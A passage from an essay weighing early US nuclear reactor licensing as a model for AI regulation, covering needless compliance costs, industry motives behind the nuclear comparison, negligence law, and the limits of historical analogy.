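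The interim limits of 1971 also show that a regulator can act quickly if it is willing to use pessimistic assumptions and correct them later. But a license could increase risk if developers took it as permission to hurry. Hatz describes a model of competition between developers in which Stafford and colleagues found that spending more on safety could raise total risk, because it encouraged developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

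### Costs that buy no safety

A regulator that cannot measure safety also cannot tell a useful requirement from a useless one. The rule that emergency diesels must start within seconds may even have done harm. In AI, a rule requiring two monitors could double the cost of monitoring and achieve almost nothing if both missed the same problems. Another reader of the LessWrong essay, who had worked on large cloud computing systems, wrote that once a system is about 99.9% reliable, the drawbacks of each further improvement far outweigh the benefits. Those drawbacks include slower development and missing features.

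Regulators can reduce the waste by reserving the strictest rules for models that could do great harm, preferring safeguards that would help against many different failures, and giving each requirement an expiry date, renewing it only if the evidence supports it. The NRC waited until the 1990s to look systematically for unnecessary burdens, which it could do by then because it had risk calculations to show which rules mattered. An AI regulator would have no such calculations for some time.

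Those who favor strict early rules can reply that a government can drop a useless requirement later, but nobody can take back a published model. That is a good reason to be careful about publishing models, but it does not show that any particular safety margin is worth its cost.

### Borrowing the name without the standards

AI executives have called for something like nuclear regulation since 2023, and critics suspect they want the reassurance of the comparison without the obligations. In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the rush to power AI is undermining nuclear regulation. They estimate that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. They criticize plans to use generative AI to speed up reactor licensing, and the promotion of new reactor types on timescales they consider infeasible. If they are right, the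 AI industry stands to gain from weakening the same licensing system it holds up as a model.

Current AI practice differs widely from early reactor licensing. Edward Teller said that the trials of a reactor "had to be on paper", while Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). The White House accord is voluntary, whereas a company needed the AEC's consent to load fuel into a commercial reactor.

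People outside the industry also borrow selectively from this history. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a model because it put one federal regulator in charge and encouraged commercial development, but Congress ended that arrangement in 1974.

This objection is about the motives of some of the people who make the comparison. It is a reason to read their proposals closely, especially to see whether the developer would have to prove its case and whether the regulator could refuse. Victor points out that the nuclear industry policed itself effectively after Three Mile Island because every utility knew that one bad performer could ruin them all. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also urges AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry. But Victor adds that almost every successful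 case of self-regulation had a government ready to step in, and he sees no such threat from Washington at present.

Courts might supply some of the pressure. Kierans and colleagues explain that American judges decide negligence by how much care is reasonable, even if a whole industry takes less. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A company that has publicly said its product needs nuclear-level care might find it harder to defend taking less care than that.

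### Whether nuclear history is the right guide

Klyman and Piliero prefer to draw on several fields, including aviation and biosecurity. They suggest that developers assess risks in secure facilities before deployment, much as laboratories must before they experiment with dangerous pathogens. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes two experts who see nothing in nuclear weapons comparable to the public release of a general capability that others can improve. Civilian reactors offer no close parallel either.

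Some contrasts between nuclear technology and AI are weaker than they look. Klyman and Piliero say that a hard line separates peaceful from military uses of nuclear technology, while AI has no such line. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, answers in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and that governments settled it by negotiation. The AEC also chose its siting limits, some of them arbitrarily. So the lack of an obvious danger threshold for AI does not by itself rule out licensing.

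Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. She adds a caution from Ord and from Zaidi and Dafoe that history happened only once, so the alternatives can't be observed directly. The AEC licensed dozens of plants before 1975 without a severe accident that harmed the public. But a few hundred reactor-years are too few to show whether its methods were the reason, and there is no record of how the 1960s would have gone under stricter rules or none.

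Many AI failures, such as a deleted file or a wrong payment, are frequent and fairly small, so developers can learn from them by counting them, as engineers learned from thousands of boiler explosions before they wrote the boiler code. The reactor reviewers' methods become relevant when a single failure could do too much damage to be an acceptable way to learn.
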